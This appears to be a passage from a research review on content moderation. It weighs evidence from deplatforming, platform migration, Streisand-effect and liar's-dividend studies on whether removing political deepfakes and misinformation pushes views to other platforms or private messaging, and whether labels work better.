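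The second condition is doubtful because the policy began just as the first vaccines became available, and a forecast based on the previous year can't include the interest they created. The researchers used pro-vaccine pages and groups to allow for this, but they had only eight such groups. Compared with those, the rise in anti-vaccine groups was 22% and no longer statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the removals did not produce a lasting fall in engagement, but weak evidence that they increased it.

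Broniatowski and colleagues blame Facebook's design. Administrators of anti-vaccine pages link to each other's pages, so followers of a deleted page can easily find another. Groups and pages often post the same links within seconds of each other, so a copy survives when Facebook removes one. The news feed also favours posts that get many reactions.

Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) directly challenged McCabe and colleagues in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They collected more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022 and sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. Vaccine-sceptical communities posted about 25% of the tweets before Twitter started removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their tweets also got about two and a half times as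 many retweets per follower.

After Twitter banned 70,000 accounts, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from the community around Trump's account were 86% below the forecast. From March 2021, when Twitter adopted a policy of banning accounts after five violations, they were still 64% below it, but the odds for two neighbouring communities of right-wing influencers and commentators were 3.6 and 2.7 times the forecast. The researchers conclude that bans on Twitter appear to be counterproductive.

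This conclusion seems too strong. The 25% and 60% are shares of the conversation, so if people who supported vaccination got their injections and stopped tweeting about it, the sceptics' share would rise even if the sceptics tweeted less. Vaccine mandates also gave opponents a new grievance in 2021. Broniatowski and colleagues reply that an outside event could hide a successful policy only if it coincided precisely with Twitter's actions. But a gradual change in who cares about vaccines could produce a gradual rise over two years without any precise timing. They also say that they are reporting associations, not claiming that the bans caused the increase. Even so, the growth of the neighbouring communities counts against the expectation that bans shrink a whole subject.

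The two studies of the January ban can both be right. McCabe and colleagues found that links to unreliable sites fell within days, while Broniatowski and colleagues followed one topic for almost two years. In an election the short-term result may matter more, because a platform that bans accounts in October needs the effect to last only until the vote. The vaccine studies are probably a better guide to long-running claims that thousands of people want to repeat, such as that elections are rigged.

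### Accounts that post AI-made political media

Most of this evidence concerns people or groups with an established following, but AI-made misinformation often comes from accounts without one. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts that X users corrected between January 2023 and January 2025 through Community Notes, the platform's system of user-written notes. According to the notes, 6,024 of the posts contained AI-generated material. These posts tended to come from smaller and newer accounts than the other misleading posts, yet they were significantly more likely to go viral.

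A post from a small account can go viral only if people share it or the platform recommends it, so the account's follower count matters less, and so does losing those followers. A banned influencer loses an audience built over years, but the operator of an anonymous account opened last month loses very little, especially if replacements are ready. The data are limited here because they include a lot of entertainment and because a post that hardly anyone sees is unlikely to get a note. But they are consistent with the Talarico video, which apparently came from a new account.

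Some accounts that post AI-made political images have a following to lose. Chen and colleagues identified the 128 most influential sharers of such images before the 2024 election, based on how many they posted and how often other users retweeted them. About 83% paid for X Premium, a subscription that gives their replies and posts priority. X had suspended none of the 128 by the time the researchers checked, although it had suspended 10 of the 175 most influential sharers of AI-written text. Banning these accounts would probably reduce their audience, as it did for other influencers, but a platform has no grounds to ban them if their images break no rule.

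Platforms are even more reluctant to ban politicians. Only 28 of the 165 bans in the influencer study involved people the researchers classed as politicians, including fringe figures such as David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader. The results for this group are too uncertain to show whether bans work better or worse on them than on anyone else. Twitter banned Trump only after the Capitol riot, and reinstated him in November 2022. An AI-made clip of an opponent, like the one Derrick Van Orden posted of Rebecca Cooke, is a much smaller offence. Parties and campaign groups also buy much of their audience through advertising, including on television, so losing a social media account would hurt them less than it hurts an influencer.

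## Movement to other platforms after a removal or ban

People who lose an account on a big platform often open one on an alternative platform, meaning a smaller service with looser rules. Gab and Gettr resemble Twitter, Rumble and BitChute resemble YouTube, and some channels on the messaging app Telegram attract the same users. Views that a ban or takedown moves to these services count as displacement.

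After a platform removes a post or bans an account, the poster can open an account elsewhere, and the audience can start visiting another service with or without the poster. Somebody can also upload the file elsewhere while the poster and audience stay where they are. Most research covers posters and audiences, because researchers can follow usernames and browsing histories. But when X deletes a deepfake from an anonymous account, the poster has few followers to bring along and the viewers have little reason to leave X, so the file's spread to other platforms probably matters most.

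### Banned posters on Gab and Gettr

In *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, Ali, Saeed and colleagues took 29 million Gab posts, written by 322,397 users between 2016 and 2018, and looked for suspended Twitter and Reddit accounts with the same usernames as the Gab users. Because two people can pick the same username, the researchers trained a classifier to judge whether matching accounts belonged to the same person. It was right 94.5% of the time.

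The people who had moved from Twitter averaged 7,764 followers there and 167 on Gab, about 2% as many. They posted more often on Gab than they had on Twitter. Among those whose Gab accounts the researchers could date, 59% opened the account after their last activity on Twitter. The other 41% already had one, so the suspension did not bring them there, and some of their Gab followers probably began following them before it.

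The sample includes only people who were active on Gab, so it leaves out everyone who stopped posting after a suspension. It also leaves out people who changed their usernames. Most of the Twitter records came from the Wayback Machine, a web archive that probably saves popular accounts more often than obscure ones, so the average Twitter follower count may be too high for a typical banned user. Correcting for that would narrow the follower gap between Twitter and Gab but is unlikely to close it.

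*The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared two groups of verified Gettr users between July 2021 and May 2022. Twitter had suspended the 454 people in one group, while the 1,588 in the other still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the suspended group were active on Gettr. Of the other group, 10% were active on Gettr and 69% on Twitter. The suspended users were thus almost as active on Gettr as the others were on Twitter.

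The followers of suspended users were less committed to Gettr. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined on 2 January 2022, after Twitter suspended the congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene, and a wave of new users came with him. He quit ten days later. Half of the ordinary users who registered in July 2021 had gone idle after 216 days, compared with 68 days for those who registered in January 2022. Suspended users who had joined in July did not leave any faster after Rogan quit.

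Mekacher and colleagues measured activity, not how many people saw the posts. They found that the audience on Gettr was politically uniform. Tulsi Gabbard was the only Democratic politician with a known account, while 32 Republican politicians had been active there. A fake about a Democratic candidate that moved to Gettr would therefore mostly reach people who were already going to vote against the candidate, though it might make them more likely to vote.

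### Audiences in January 2021

The best evidence on audiences comes from a single month. Twitter banned Donald Trump on 8 January 2021. Parler, a Twitter-like service popular with his supporters, had about 2.3 million daily users. It went offline three days after the ban because Amazon had stopped hosting it, and returned on 25 February.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) is based on two panels with a total of 112,705 Americans who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their computers or phones. Gab and Rumble gained users while Parler was down, and more people used fringe platforms overall than before the shutdown, but this could have been because the Capitol riot made people curious. To isolate the effect of the shutdown, the researchers compared 344 people who had spent more than three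 minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe platforms but hardly any Parler.

Parler's shutdown lowered its users' chance of visiting the platform on a given day by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points on phones. It raised their chance of visiting another fringe platform by 10.9 and 15.9 points, respectively. The net change was small and not statistically significant.

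This is the strongest evidence that an audience can move almost entirely, but it concerns an unusual case. Everybody on Parler lost access at once, and several similar services were easy to reach, whereas someone who can't find a deleted clip on X can still use the rest of the platform. The researchers also counted visits, so a person who opened Gab for a minute counts as much as one who spent the evening on Parler.

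Twitter's ban of Trump is a closer comparison because most of his followers could keep using the platform. Wei and Yang (2025), in *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, analysed the desktop browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users from 1 January to 18 February 2021, leaving out the day of the Capitol riot and the day after. They counted page views on Twitter and on 28 alternative sites, including social platforms such as Gab and news sites such as Breitbart.

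Twitter use did not change immediately after the ban but declined slightly over the following weeks. Views of the alternative sites jumped by about 6% and then tapered off. People who started using those sites more did not, on the whole, use Twitter less, so the new visits mostly added to their usual browsing.

Use of the alternative sites was already rising in the first five days of January, so how long the extra visits lasted depends on whether that rise would have continued anyway. Wei and Yang's estimates imply that the extra visits lasted about 8 days if it would have continued, and about 39 days if use would have stayed level. The longer figure may be nearer the truth, because five days that include a public holiday are a poor basis for a trend.

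The results differed by the political leaning of the news people read. Among people who had read at least ten pages of right-leaning news in early January, daily use of alternative social platforms, summed across platforms, rose about 12 percentage points, while daily use of alternative news sites such as The Epoch Times fell by about the same amount. Wei and Yang suggest that Twitter's removals had reduced the flow of links to those sites. People who read mainly left-leaning news showed no such shift to alternative platforms.

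Parler's shutdown complicates this study, since it came three days after Trump's ban. Some Twitter users who turned to Gab or BitChute had probably lost Parler as well. Wei and Yang got similar results using YouTube users as a comparison group, but that comparison controls better for the riot, which everyone knew about, than for the loss of Parler. The data also leave out phones, where the Nielsen panel showed much more Parler use.

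Buntain, Innes and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Platform Reactions to the Post-January 6 Deplatforming*, tracked links, searches and posts before and after the riot and the bans that followed. Links to Gab on Twitter and Reddit rose sharply, as did Google searches for it, while links to Parler fell. Daily posts in their Gab sample rose from about 58,000 in the month before the riot to 129,000 in the month after, then fell to about 74,000 by April. Searches fell faster: on a scale where January is 100, US searches for Gab were at 3 in December, 19 in February and 6 in April. The researchers say they can't tell how much of this the bans caused, because news coverage and the riot itself also led people to search.

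In the same data, public Facebook pages and groups posted about Rumble 234,320 times between October 2020 and April 2021, often to tell followers where to find a channel if Facebook or YouTube banned it. Political posts of this kind peaked at more than 1,100 on 13 January 2021.

### The displacement ratio for people who move

None of these researchers counted views, so D, the ratio of displaced to prevented views, can only be estimated roughly from followers and daily visits. The row for Britain First, a British far-right group that Facebook banned in 2018, uses figures cited by Buntain and colleagues.

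| Case | Lost | Gained elsewhere | Gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended Twitter users on Gab | 7,764 followers each | 167 followers each | 0.02 |
| Britain First, from Facebook to Gab | 1.8 million followers | 12,000 followers | 0.01 |
| Parler users on phones | 17.6 points of daily visits | 15.9 points | 0.9 |
| Parler users on computers | 7.4 points of daily visits | 10.9 points | 1.5 |

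The ratios are close to 0 for moves from a mainstream platform to Gab and near 1 for moves between fringe platforms. This fits the suggestion that bans mostly remove casual viewers, since Parler's users had already made the effort to join a fringe platform.

Follower counts would understate D if people on Gab see more of what they follow, or if banned users post more. But even if a banned user posts twice as often on Gab as on Twitter, each Gab follower would have to be about 23 times as likely to see a given post as each Twitter follower was for D to reach 1. Followers on BitChute or Telegram would also raise D, and some far-right YouTubers built similar audiences on BitChute, according to research that Buntain and colleagues cite. For most people, though, D is probably well below 1. The year-long falls in searches and Wikipedia views that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found for banned influencers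 also support this.

Famous people can be an exception, because journalists keep covering them when they change platforms. Trump launched his own platform, Truth Social, after his ban. *Trump, Twitter, and Truth Social* (Zhang, Lukito and colleagues, 2025) found that the reposts he got there, like his earlier retweets, predicted how much related news coverage followed. His audience on Truth Social was much smaller than the 88 million followers he had on Twitter, but that comparison leaves out people who read about his posts in the news.

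### Harsher talk on smaller platforms

A low D means that fewer people see a banned user's posts. It doesn't measure what happens among the people who still see them. Several researchers worry that these people become more extreme, but the evidence is mixed.

Ali and colleagues scored posts with software that estimates how toxic a comment is. Former Reddit users became more toxic on Gab. About 60% of former Twitter users became slightly less toxic, while about 20% became much more toxic. On Gettr, Mekacher and colleagues found no significant difference in toxicity between people Twitter had suspended and people it had not. Those with accounts on both platforms were ruder on Twitter, partly because they could find opponents to insult there.

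Buntain and colleagues found that hate speech on Gab rose after January 2021 and stayed high, but they can't tell how much of the increase came from new arrivals and how much from existing users who changed their behavior. Human judgements also confirmed only 44% of the posts their classifier flagged as hate speech. The classifier's error rate stayed steady over time, so the increase is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

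Jeremy Blackburn, who worked on the Gab study, asked in Binghamton University's *Study shows users banned from social platforms go elsewhere with increased toxicity* whether it is worse for more people to see such material or for a committed few to see a more extreme version. A small, committed audience can matter a great deal. Blackburn said that much of the planning for the Capitol riot took place on Parler. Mekacher and colleagues found that activity among Brazilian Gettr users became unusually concentrated around a few accounts before the January 2023 attack on government buildings in Brasília.

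Toxicity scores are of little use for judging political deepfakes because they measure rudeness. A fake newscast in which a calm presenter announces that polling stations have closed would score close to zero.

### Differences between platforms' rules

Tamar Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, tracked 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms for her 2025 book *Safe Havens for Hate*, according to Olaizola Rosenblat's (2025) review, *Whack-a-Mole No More*. She found that these groups look for a platform that will tolerate their posts and still has a large audience, rather than simply choosing the one with the loosest rules. Some keep a milder version of their message on mainstream platforms and post the explicit material elsewhere.

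If that is right, a platform's takedowns matter less when a large rival has looser rules. When several platforms adopt similar rules, groups have more trouble keeping their official accounts running, but they turn to unofficial ones.

Olaizola Rosenblat points out two weaknesses in Mitts's analysis. Mitts measured a platform's strictness by counting the kinds of content its written rules prohibit, but platforms often don't enforce their rules. The supposed trade-off between audience size and tolerance also doesn't always hold, since X under Elon Musk has both a large audience and fairly light moderation.

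X matters a lot for political fakes because someone whose clip TikTok has deleted can post it on X instead of taking it to Gab and accepting 2% of the followers. The clip may stay up on X, and strangers may see it. D could therefore be much higher for a file that moves between mainstream platforms than for a person who moves to a fringe one.

### Trump's tweets on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit

The closest thing to a natural experiment on this question concerns text, not deepfakes. In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation*, Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) collected the 1,149 political tweets Trump posted between 1 November 2020 and 8 January 2021. Twitter left 830 alone, put warning labels on 303 and blocked 16. Blocking meant hiding the text behind a warning and preventing likes, replies and retweets, or in some cases making Trump delete the tweet. The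 researchers then searched public Facebook pages, Instagram and Reddit for the same messages in the 24 hours after each tweet, including screenshots on Facebook and Instagram.

| Where | Blocked on Twitter (16) | Labelled (303) | Left alone (830) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Spread fastest for an hour, then stopped | Spread longest and furthest | Spread less than labelled tweets |
| Facebook | Most posts and most engagement | Fewer posts | About as many posts as labelled |
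| Instagram | Most posts, least engagement | Fewer posts | Most engagement |
| Reddit | Most posts, in communities over five times larger | Fewer posts | Fewer posts |

Twitter's block came within an hour on average and stopped retweets almost completely. But the blocked messages spread more than the others on Facebook and Reddit. Zeve Sanderson told Marco News (2021) that they drew an average of more than 300,000 engagements on Facebook.

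This could mean that the block pushed the messages onto other platforms, perhaps because people reposted them in protest. It could equally mean that Twitter blocked the messages that would have spread most on any platform. Twitter chose the 16 because they broke its rules most seriously, and false claims about a stolen election were also what Trump's supporters were most eager to share. Sanderson and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

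The blocked tweets were already gaining retweets faster than the others in the first hour, mostly before the block took effect, which favours the second explanation. A message that spreads faster at first on Twitter would probably also have done better on Facebook, even if Twitter had not blocked it. Comparing Facebook posts from before and after each block could test this further.

To estimate displacement, the researchers would need to know how the same 16 messages would have done on Facebook if Twitter had left them alone. Suppose a message got 300,000 engagements on Facebook and would have got 280,000 anyway. Only 20,000 would be due to displacement, but the data would show only the total. Trump had tens of millions of followers on Facebook and often posted the same text on both platforms. If the researchers' count includes his own posts, much of the engagement may come from people who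 followed him on Facebook and had never seen the tweet.

Even an unbiased estimate from these tweets would apply only partly to AI-made fakes. Anyone can copy a sentence in seconds, and a president's blocked tweet is news. Most deepfakes come from little-known people, so a takedown is less likely to make anyone look for a copy. But people have more reason to save and repost a striking video than a line of text.

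### Deepfakes on several platforms at once

No published study appears to have measured whether political deepfakes move to other platforms after removal by following one across X, Facebook, TikTok, Telegram and WhatsApp. Husna Tamanna's *Same Frame, Different Story* (2026), which compares political deepfakes across platforms, describes even how they spread between platforms as underexplored.

The deepfake of the Irish candidate Catherine Connolly is probably the best case for studying whether a takedown moves viewers to another platform. The copy on X stayed online after Meta deleted the one on Facebook, but nobody has published data on when the X copy received its views. Faster growth in views after Facebook's takedown would suggest displacement, but if the pattern didn't change, the two audiences were probably separate from the start.

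When operators upload a fake to several platforms on the first day, as Matryoshka does on X, TikTok and Bluesky, the copies are likely to reach separate audiences. A takedown on one platform then leaves the other copies online but doesn't cause any movement between platforms. To an outside observer, this looks much like displacement, because in both cases the clip is still online elsewhere.

Researchers also lack the data to measure how much removed media moves to other platforms. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) found that misinformation made up about 25% of the posts people in Europe saw on TikTok, weighted by exposure, up from about 20% in the previous round. The share was about 15% on Facebook and 11% on X. Researchers can't tell from these figures whether any of the increase on TikTok came from posts that other platforms had deleted. They would need hourly view counts for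 matching files on every platform, along with the exact removal times. No platform gave Science Feedback any non-public data.

### Private messages

The largest gap in the evidence is private messaging. WhatsApp has more than three billion users, and its messages are encrypted so that only the sender and recipients can read them. Outsiders can't see view counts, search messages, or list the groups that received a video. WhatsApp can't compare videos in chats with the fingerprints of banned files on its servers. Mitts's study of 67 platforms did not include WhatsApp, and the Sanderson study had access only to public posts.

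Telegram's public channels show a view count for each post, but its private groups do not. Researchers have studied WhatsApp by joining groups with open invitation links or by asking volunteers to forward what they receive. These methods can show which fakes circulate but not how many people saw them, and people who volunteer their messages are probably not typical users.

Counts of deepfake incidents can also miss fakes shared in private chats. In an analysis by the deepfake detection company identifAI, reported by IT Brief UK, X was the largest channel and TikTok the second, while Telegram and WhatsApp had smaller shares. A fake on X can reach a journalist or fact-checker within minutes, but one in a family group chat is counted only if a family member reports it. WhatsApp's small share may therefore be a poor measure of how many fakes people see there.

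The effect of a takedown on private sharing depends on whether people send a link or a file. A link in a WhatsApp group leads back to the platform, so views through it add to the public count and stop when the platform deletes the post. A downloaded file plays inside the chat, where no counter records it and no platform can delete it. A takedown therefore prevents some private views, but it also gives people a reason to send the file instead, and only the views that result from people switching to the file count as displacement.

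A platform removed the clip at 400,000 views, when it was heading for 1,000,000, and it gained 150,000 displaced views in public, giving a D of 0.25. For D to reach 1, private copies would have to add another 450,000 views that would not have happened without the removal. If each forward went to a group of 50 people who all watched, that would take 9,000 forwards, or about one for every 44 views the clip had before it was removed. WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, but each recipient can forward it again. Most clips probably get far fewer forwards than that, since few people care enough about a deleted post to track down the file, but a fake that is already in the headlines might get that many.

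## Attention and resentment caused by removal

Trying to suppress something can make more people want to see it. This is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand. In 2003 she sued an environmental activist for $50 million over an aerial photograph on his website that showed her house in Malibu. She lost, and the news coverage brought more than a million visitors to the site, according to *Censorship is Futile* (2014), a study of internet censorship in Pakistan and Turkey.

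Before Streisand's lawsuit, the photograph had been downloaded six times, twice by her own lawyers. Taking it down could have prevented almost no views, so D, the ratio of displaced to prevented views, was very large. The Talarico video had already gone viral, with about a million views before X deleted it, so publicity about the deletion would have had to bring a million more to double the total. The Streisand effect is therefore a bigger risk for fakes that few people have seen, such as most Matryoshka clips. A platform can reduce the risk by deleting such fakes without announcing it, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check what it deletes.

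For a removal to backfire in this way, people have to hear about it, care enough to look for the deleted material, and be able to find a copy. Most takedowns probably don't backfire because few people hear about them. South Korea's election commission requested more than 10,000 deletions before the June 2026 local elections, and few of them are likely to have made the news. The Streisand effect seems common partly because people rarely hear about the removals that didn't cause it.

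When a removal does become news, the extra interest can fade quickly. Kiwi Farms is a forum whose users organise harassment campaigns. On 3 September 2022, amid heavy publicity, the company Cloudflare stopped protecting it from attacks that flood a site with traffic. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that worldwide search interest in the forum rose sevenfold and that traffic to its six main domains doubled the next day. Both fell sharply within days. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar short-lived jump in attention when platforms banned influencers.

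People curious about Kiwi Farms had a name to search for and an address to visit. Someone who hears about a deleted post from an anonymous account has no name or address to look up, and will probably find news reports about the fake before finding a copy.

### Blocks and arrests by governments

The largest studies of backlash concern governments. On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. In a sample of 419,279 posts tagged with locations in mainland China, the number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376. The 53% who remained must have been using a virtual private network (VPN) to get around the block. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before the block to the sixth on the day it began.

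A VPN also gives access to other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, although Twitter had been unavailable there since 2009. Most of the newcomers followed entertainers or sports stars, but within a couple of days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did.

Political scientists call this a gateway effect, in which people who wanted to keep up a habit got a tool that also gave them access to political material. It was not a Streisand effect, because Instagram lost nearly half of its users in China. Taking down a single deepfake is unlikely to cause a gateway effect, because people don't make a habit of watching one particular deepfake. The loss of a whole service is a closer comparison, as when Parler shut down and its users moved to other fringe platforms.

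Arrests in Saudi Arabia are a better match, because they drew attention to particular people. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, Pan and Siegel (2020) studied 36 well-known online critics of the Saudi state whom it imprisoned between 2010 and 2017. Google searches for their names rose steeply after the arrests and soon returned to normal. Those released tweeted less, and in the first month they mostly praised the regime. Their followers became more critical of the monarchy, though not every difference was statistically significant.

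Tweets by the released prisoners averaged 60 retweets each in the year after release, compared with 13 in the year before arrest. The total number of retweets, replies and mentions they received did not change significantly after the arrests, so part of the increase may reflect a similar amount of attention spread over fewer tweets rather than a larger audience.

Pan and Siegel expect a backlash when repression is visible, when it targets prominent people, and when the government can't censor the reaction. A takedown differs on each count. Losing a post is a much smaller grievance than going to prison. The account that posted the Talarico video was apparently new, so it had few followers to get angry. X can also delete protest posts that share the clip again, which the Saudi government could not reliably do on Twitter. But people can look for a deleted clip without fearing arrest or having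 to install a VPN.

The comparison fits politicians better than anonymous accounts. If X had deleted Derrick Van Orden's fake of his opponent Rebecca Cooke, Van Orden could have complained to reporters and followers, and some followers would probably have reposted it. Platforms may therefore face the most backlash for deleting politicians' posts, which they are already most reluctant to delete.

The evidence from an experiment on a platform concerns the people who post, not their audience. *The Economics of Content Moderation* describes how the economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán reported randomly chosen hateful tweets to Twitter, which made Twitter more likely to delete them. The users who had posted the reported tweets were no more or less active afterwards, and no more likely to post hate again. Since a report did not guarantee deletion, the experiment could have missed a strong reaction among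 the few who lost a tweet. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that deletes political fakes at random and counts how many people then search for them.

### News coverage of removed fakes

Journalists can bring a fake, sometimes by mistake, to people who don't use the platform where it appeared. In March 2024 an AI-made recording circulated on X in which the Sudanese paramilitary leader known as Hemedti appeared to plot with civilian politicians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that members of the public made it, and that people kept sharing it as authentic after it had been declared AI-generated. Sudan's national television also shared it.

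News reports about a political deepfake often say that it is fake. No published study appears to have measured how much of a deepfake's audience came from such reports, but it could easily be most of it. The fake bulletin about the Irish candidate Catherine Connolly had almost 30,000 views on Facebook when Meta removed it. If a single television report about it reached 300,000 people, that report would have had about ten times the audience. Researchers could measure this by asking voters in a survey whether they have heard of the clip, where they first came across it, and whether they thought it was real.

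Only some of this coverage results from the takedown. Lead Stories published its article on the Talarico fake while the post was still up, so the deletion can't have caused it. Reporters cover a fake because it is striking, has spread, or has drawn a complaint from the candidate, and the removal may add only a line to a story they would have written anyway. A quick removal could even prevent coverage if the fake disappears before it becomes newsworthy.

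Whether coverage does any harm depends on the claim. The Connolly video claimed that she had withdrawn and that the vote was off, and anyone who learns that this is false is no longer misled. An accusation is harder to undo. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* describes an experiment in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. Participants probably stopped thinking about the clips after the experiment, whereas a voter may hear about a campaign deepfake every day until the election.

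A report that describes an accusation without showing the clip should spare its audience the most vivid part, but it still tells most of them about something they had never heard.

### Public support for removal

Most Americans seem to accept removal of harmful falsehoods in principle. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) presented 2,564 Americans with hypothetical cases of users who had denied an election result, the Holocaust or climate change, or had spread false claims about vaccines. The researchers randomly varied details such as the poster's party and number of followers to see which ones changed people's decisions.

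A majority preferred stopping harmful misinformation to protecting free speech. People were more willing to delete a post than to suspend the account, and more willing to do either if the consequences were severe or the user had posted misinformation before. The poster's party and number of followers made little or no difference. In all four kinds of case, Republicans were less willing to act than Democrats or independents.

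Disagreement about facts doesn't fully explain the partisan gap over removing content. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed people false headlines that favoured one party or the other. Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship. Better fact-checking would therefore not settle the argument. There was also some evidence that Democrats were more lenient towards falsehoods that helped their own side.

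Neither study included questions about deepfakes. People may be more willing to remove a video that shows a real person saying something they never said, because it wrongs that person, but they may be less willing if they see the video as a joke.

In the United States, though, even an impartially enforced ban on deceptive synthetic media would probably affect Republicans more than Democrats. Republican advertisers placed most of the AI-made ads that the Wesleyan Media Project counted in 2026. If ordinary posts follow a similar pattern, the ban would delete more Republican posts, and Republican voters are also the most likely to see a deletion as censorship.

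It is unclear whether this resentment leads to more views, because both studies measured opinions and not what people share. It may have a larger effect on company policy. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme, it also loosened some of its rules and said it had been censoring too much. If complaints lead a company to delete less, later fakes get more views, and a calculation of D for any single clip would not include those views.

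### Politicians who call real recordings fake

Deepfakes give politicians a new excuse when a real recording embarrasses them. The benefit of falsely calling it fake is known as the liar's dividend. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made political video, cites a September 2025 Associated Press report about a video of items being thrown from the White House. President Trump said the video was AI-generated after his own team had indicated it was real.

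The main evidence that calling a real story fake works comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw a made-up response in which the politician called the story fake. In one version the politician said that it is hard to know what is true these days, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

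Against written reports, both versions raised support for the politician compared with saying nothing, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations respectively. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

Three of the four tests against video found no significant gain in support. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people find video harder to dismiss than text. But fieldwork ended in 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available, so the result may be out of date.

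Part of the dividend may also come simply from denying the story. Calling a story misinformation did not raise support significantly more than a plain denial did, though it raised support 0.10 standard deviations more than an apology did. In a further experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain in support.

A newer study, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find that politicians can benefit from calling real video fake. In the study, 182 people in Germany, most of them students, watched real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were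 more likely to think the video was manipulated.

This is weaker evidence against Schiff and colleagues than it seems, because the two studies made different comparisons. An apology confirms that the politician did something wrong, so the apology itself may have lowered the ratings and caused some of the gap. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated that greater doubt about the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap, or about a sixth.

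Outside experiments, a denial can fail almost completely. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-made, although investigations found it authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked replies on X and found that 1.9% accepted the claim and 91.4% expressed distrust. Many people replied that AI could not yet imitate three people talking over each other with inside jokes and local slang. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much less convincing now.

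No published experiment appears to have tested whether visible takedowns make people more or less likely to believe liars who dismiss real videos as fake. Takedowns could help these liars, because every announced removal reminds people that fakes are common, and general warnings about deepfakes can already make voters doubt real videos. Takedowns could also hurt them if platforms deleted fakes so reliably that people took a video's survival as a sign that it was real. Platforms took no action on roughly half of the reported AI-made election items in Ireland, so survival is currently a poor sign that a video is real.

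An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same real video and the same denial. Some would first see a notice that the platform had deleted a fake video of the same politician, and others would first see a notice that it had checked the real video and left it up. The Sudanese replies, many of which cited Ardol's reputation, suggest that neither notice would change many committed opponents' minds. Voters who had never heard of the politician would probably be easier to sway.

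## Labels as an alternative to removal

A platform can also label a political fake instead of removing it. Users then don't have to look for a copy elsewhere, and the poster has less to complain about. But most people who would have seen the fake still see it, so a label helps only if it changes what they believe or stops them from sharing the fake.

### Who attaches labels and what they say

| Label | What a viewer learns | Who attaches it |
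|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" or similar | How somebody made the file | The uploader, or the platform if it recognises the file as AI-made |
| Warning or fact-check | That the claim is false or the video is a fake | The platform, often after a review by fact-checkers |
| Community Note | Context that users have written, often with a link to a source | X, once enough users who tend to disagree with each other rate the note helpful |

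A "made with AI" label does not indicate whether a post is true. The Republican ad in which a synthetic Talarico reads out his own old posts would need a label, although he did write the posts. A real photograph of a riot in another country, posted as a riot at a local polling station, would not need one. Such miscaptioned media is far more common than AI-made media. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) classified about 150,000 pairs of X posts and users' corrective notes. Of the image posts, 60% used real pictures in a misleading way and 16% used AI-made ones. For video, the figures were 76% and 13%.

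### Labels for AI-made images and text

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels under the image. Participants then said how likely they would be to share the post and, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

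In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 44th. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "False" label by 0.23. In the second experiment, a label that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label barely changed people's stated willingness to share, which fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other. Neither change was statistically significant. Some people said they hadn't noticed the label at first even though they were looking at a single post, so more would probably miss it in a crowded feed.

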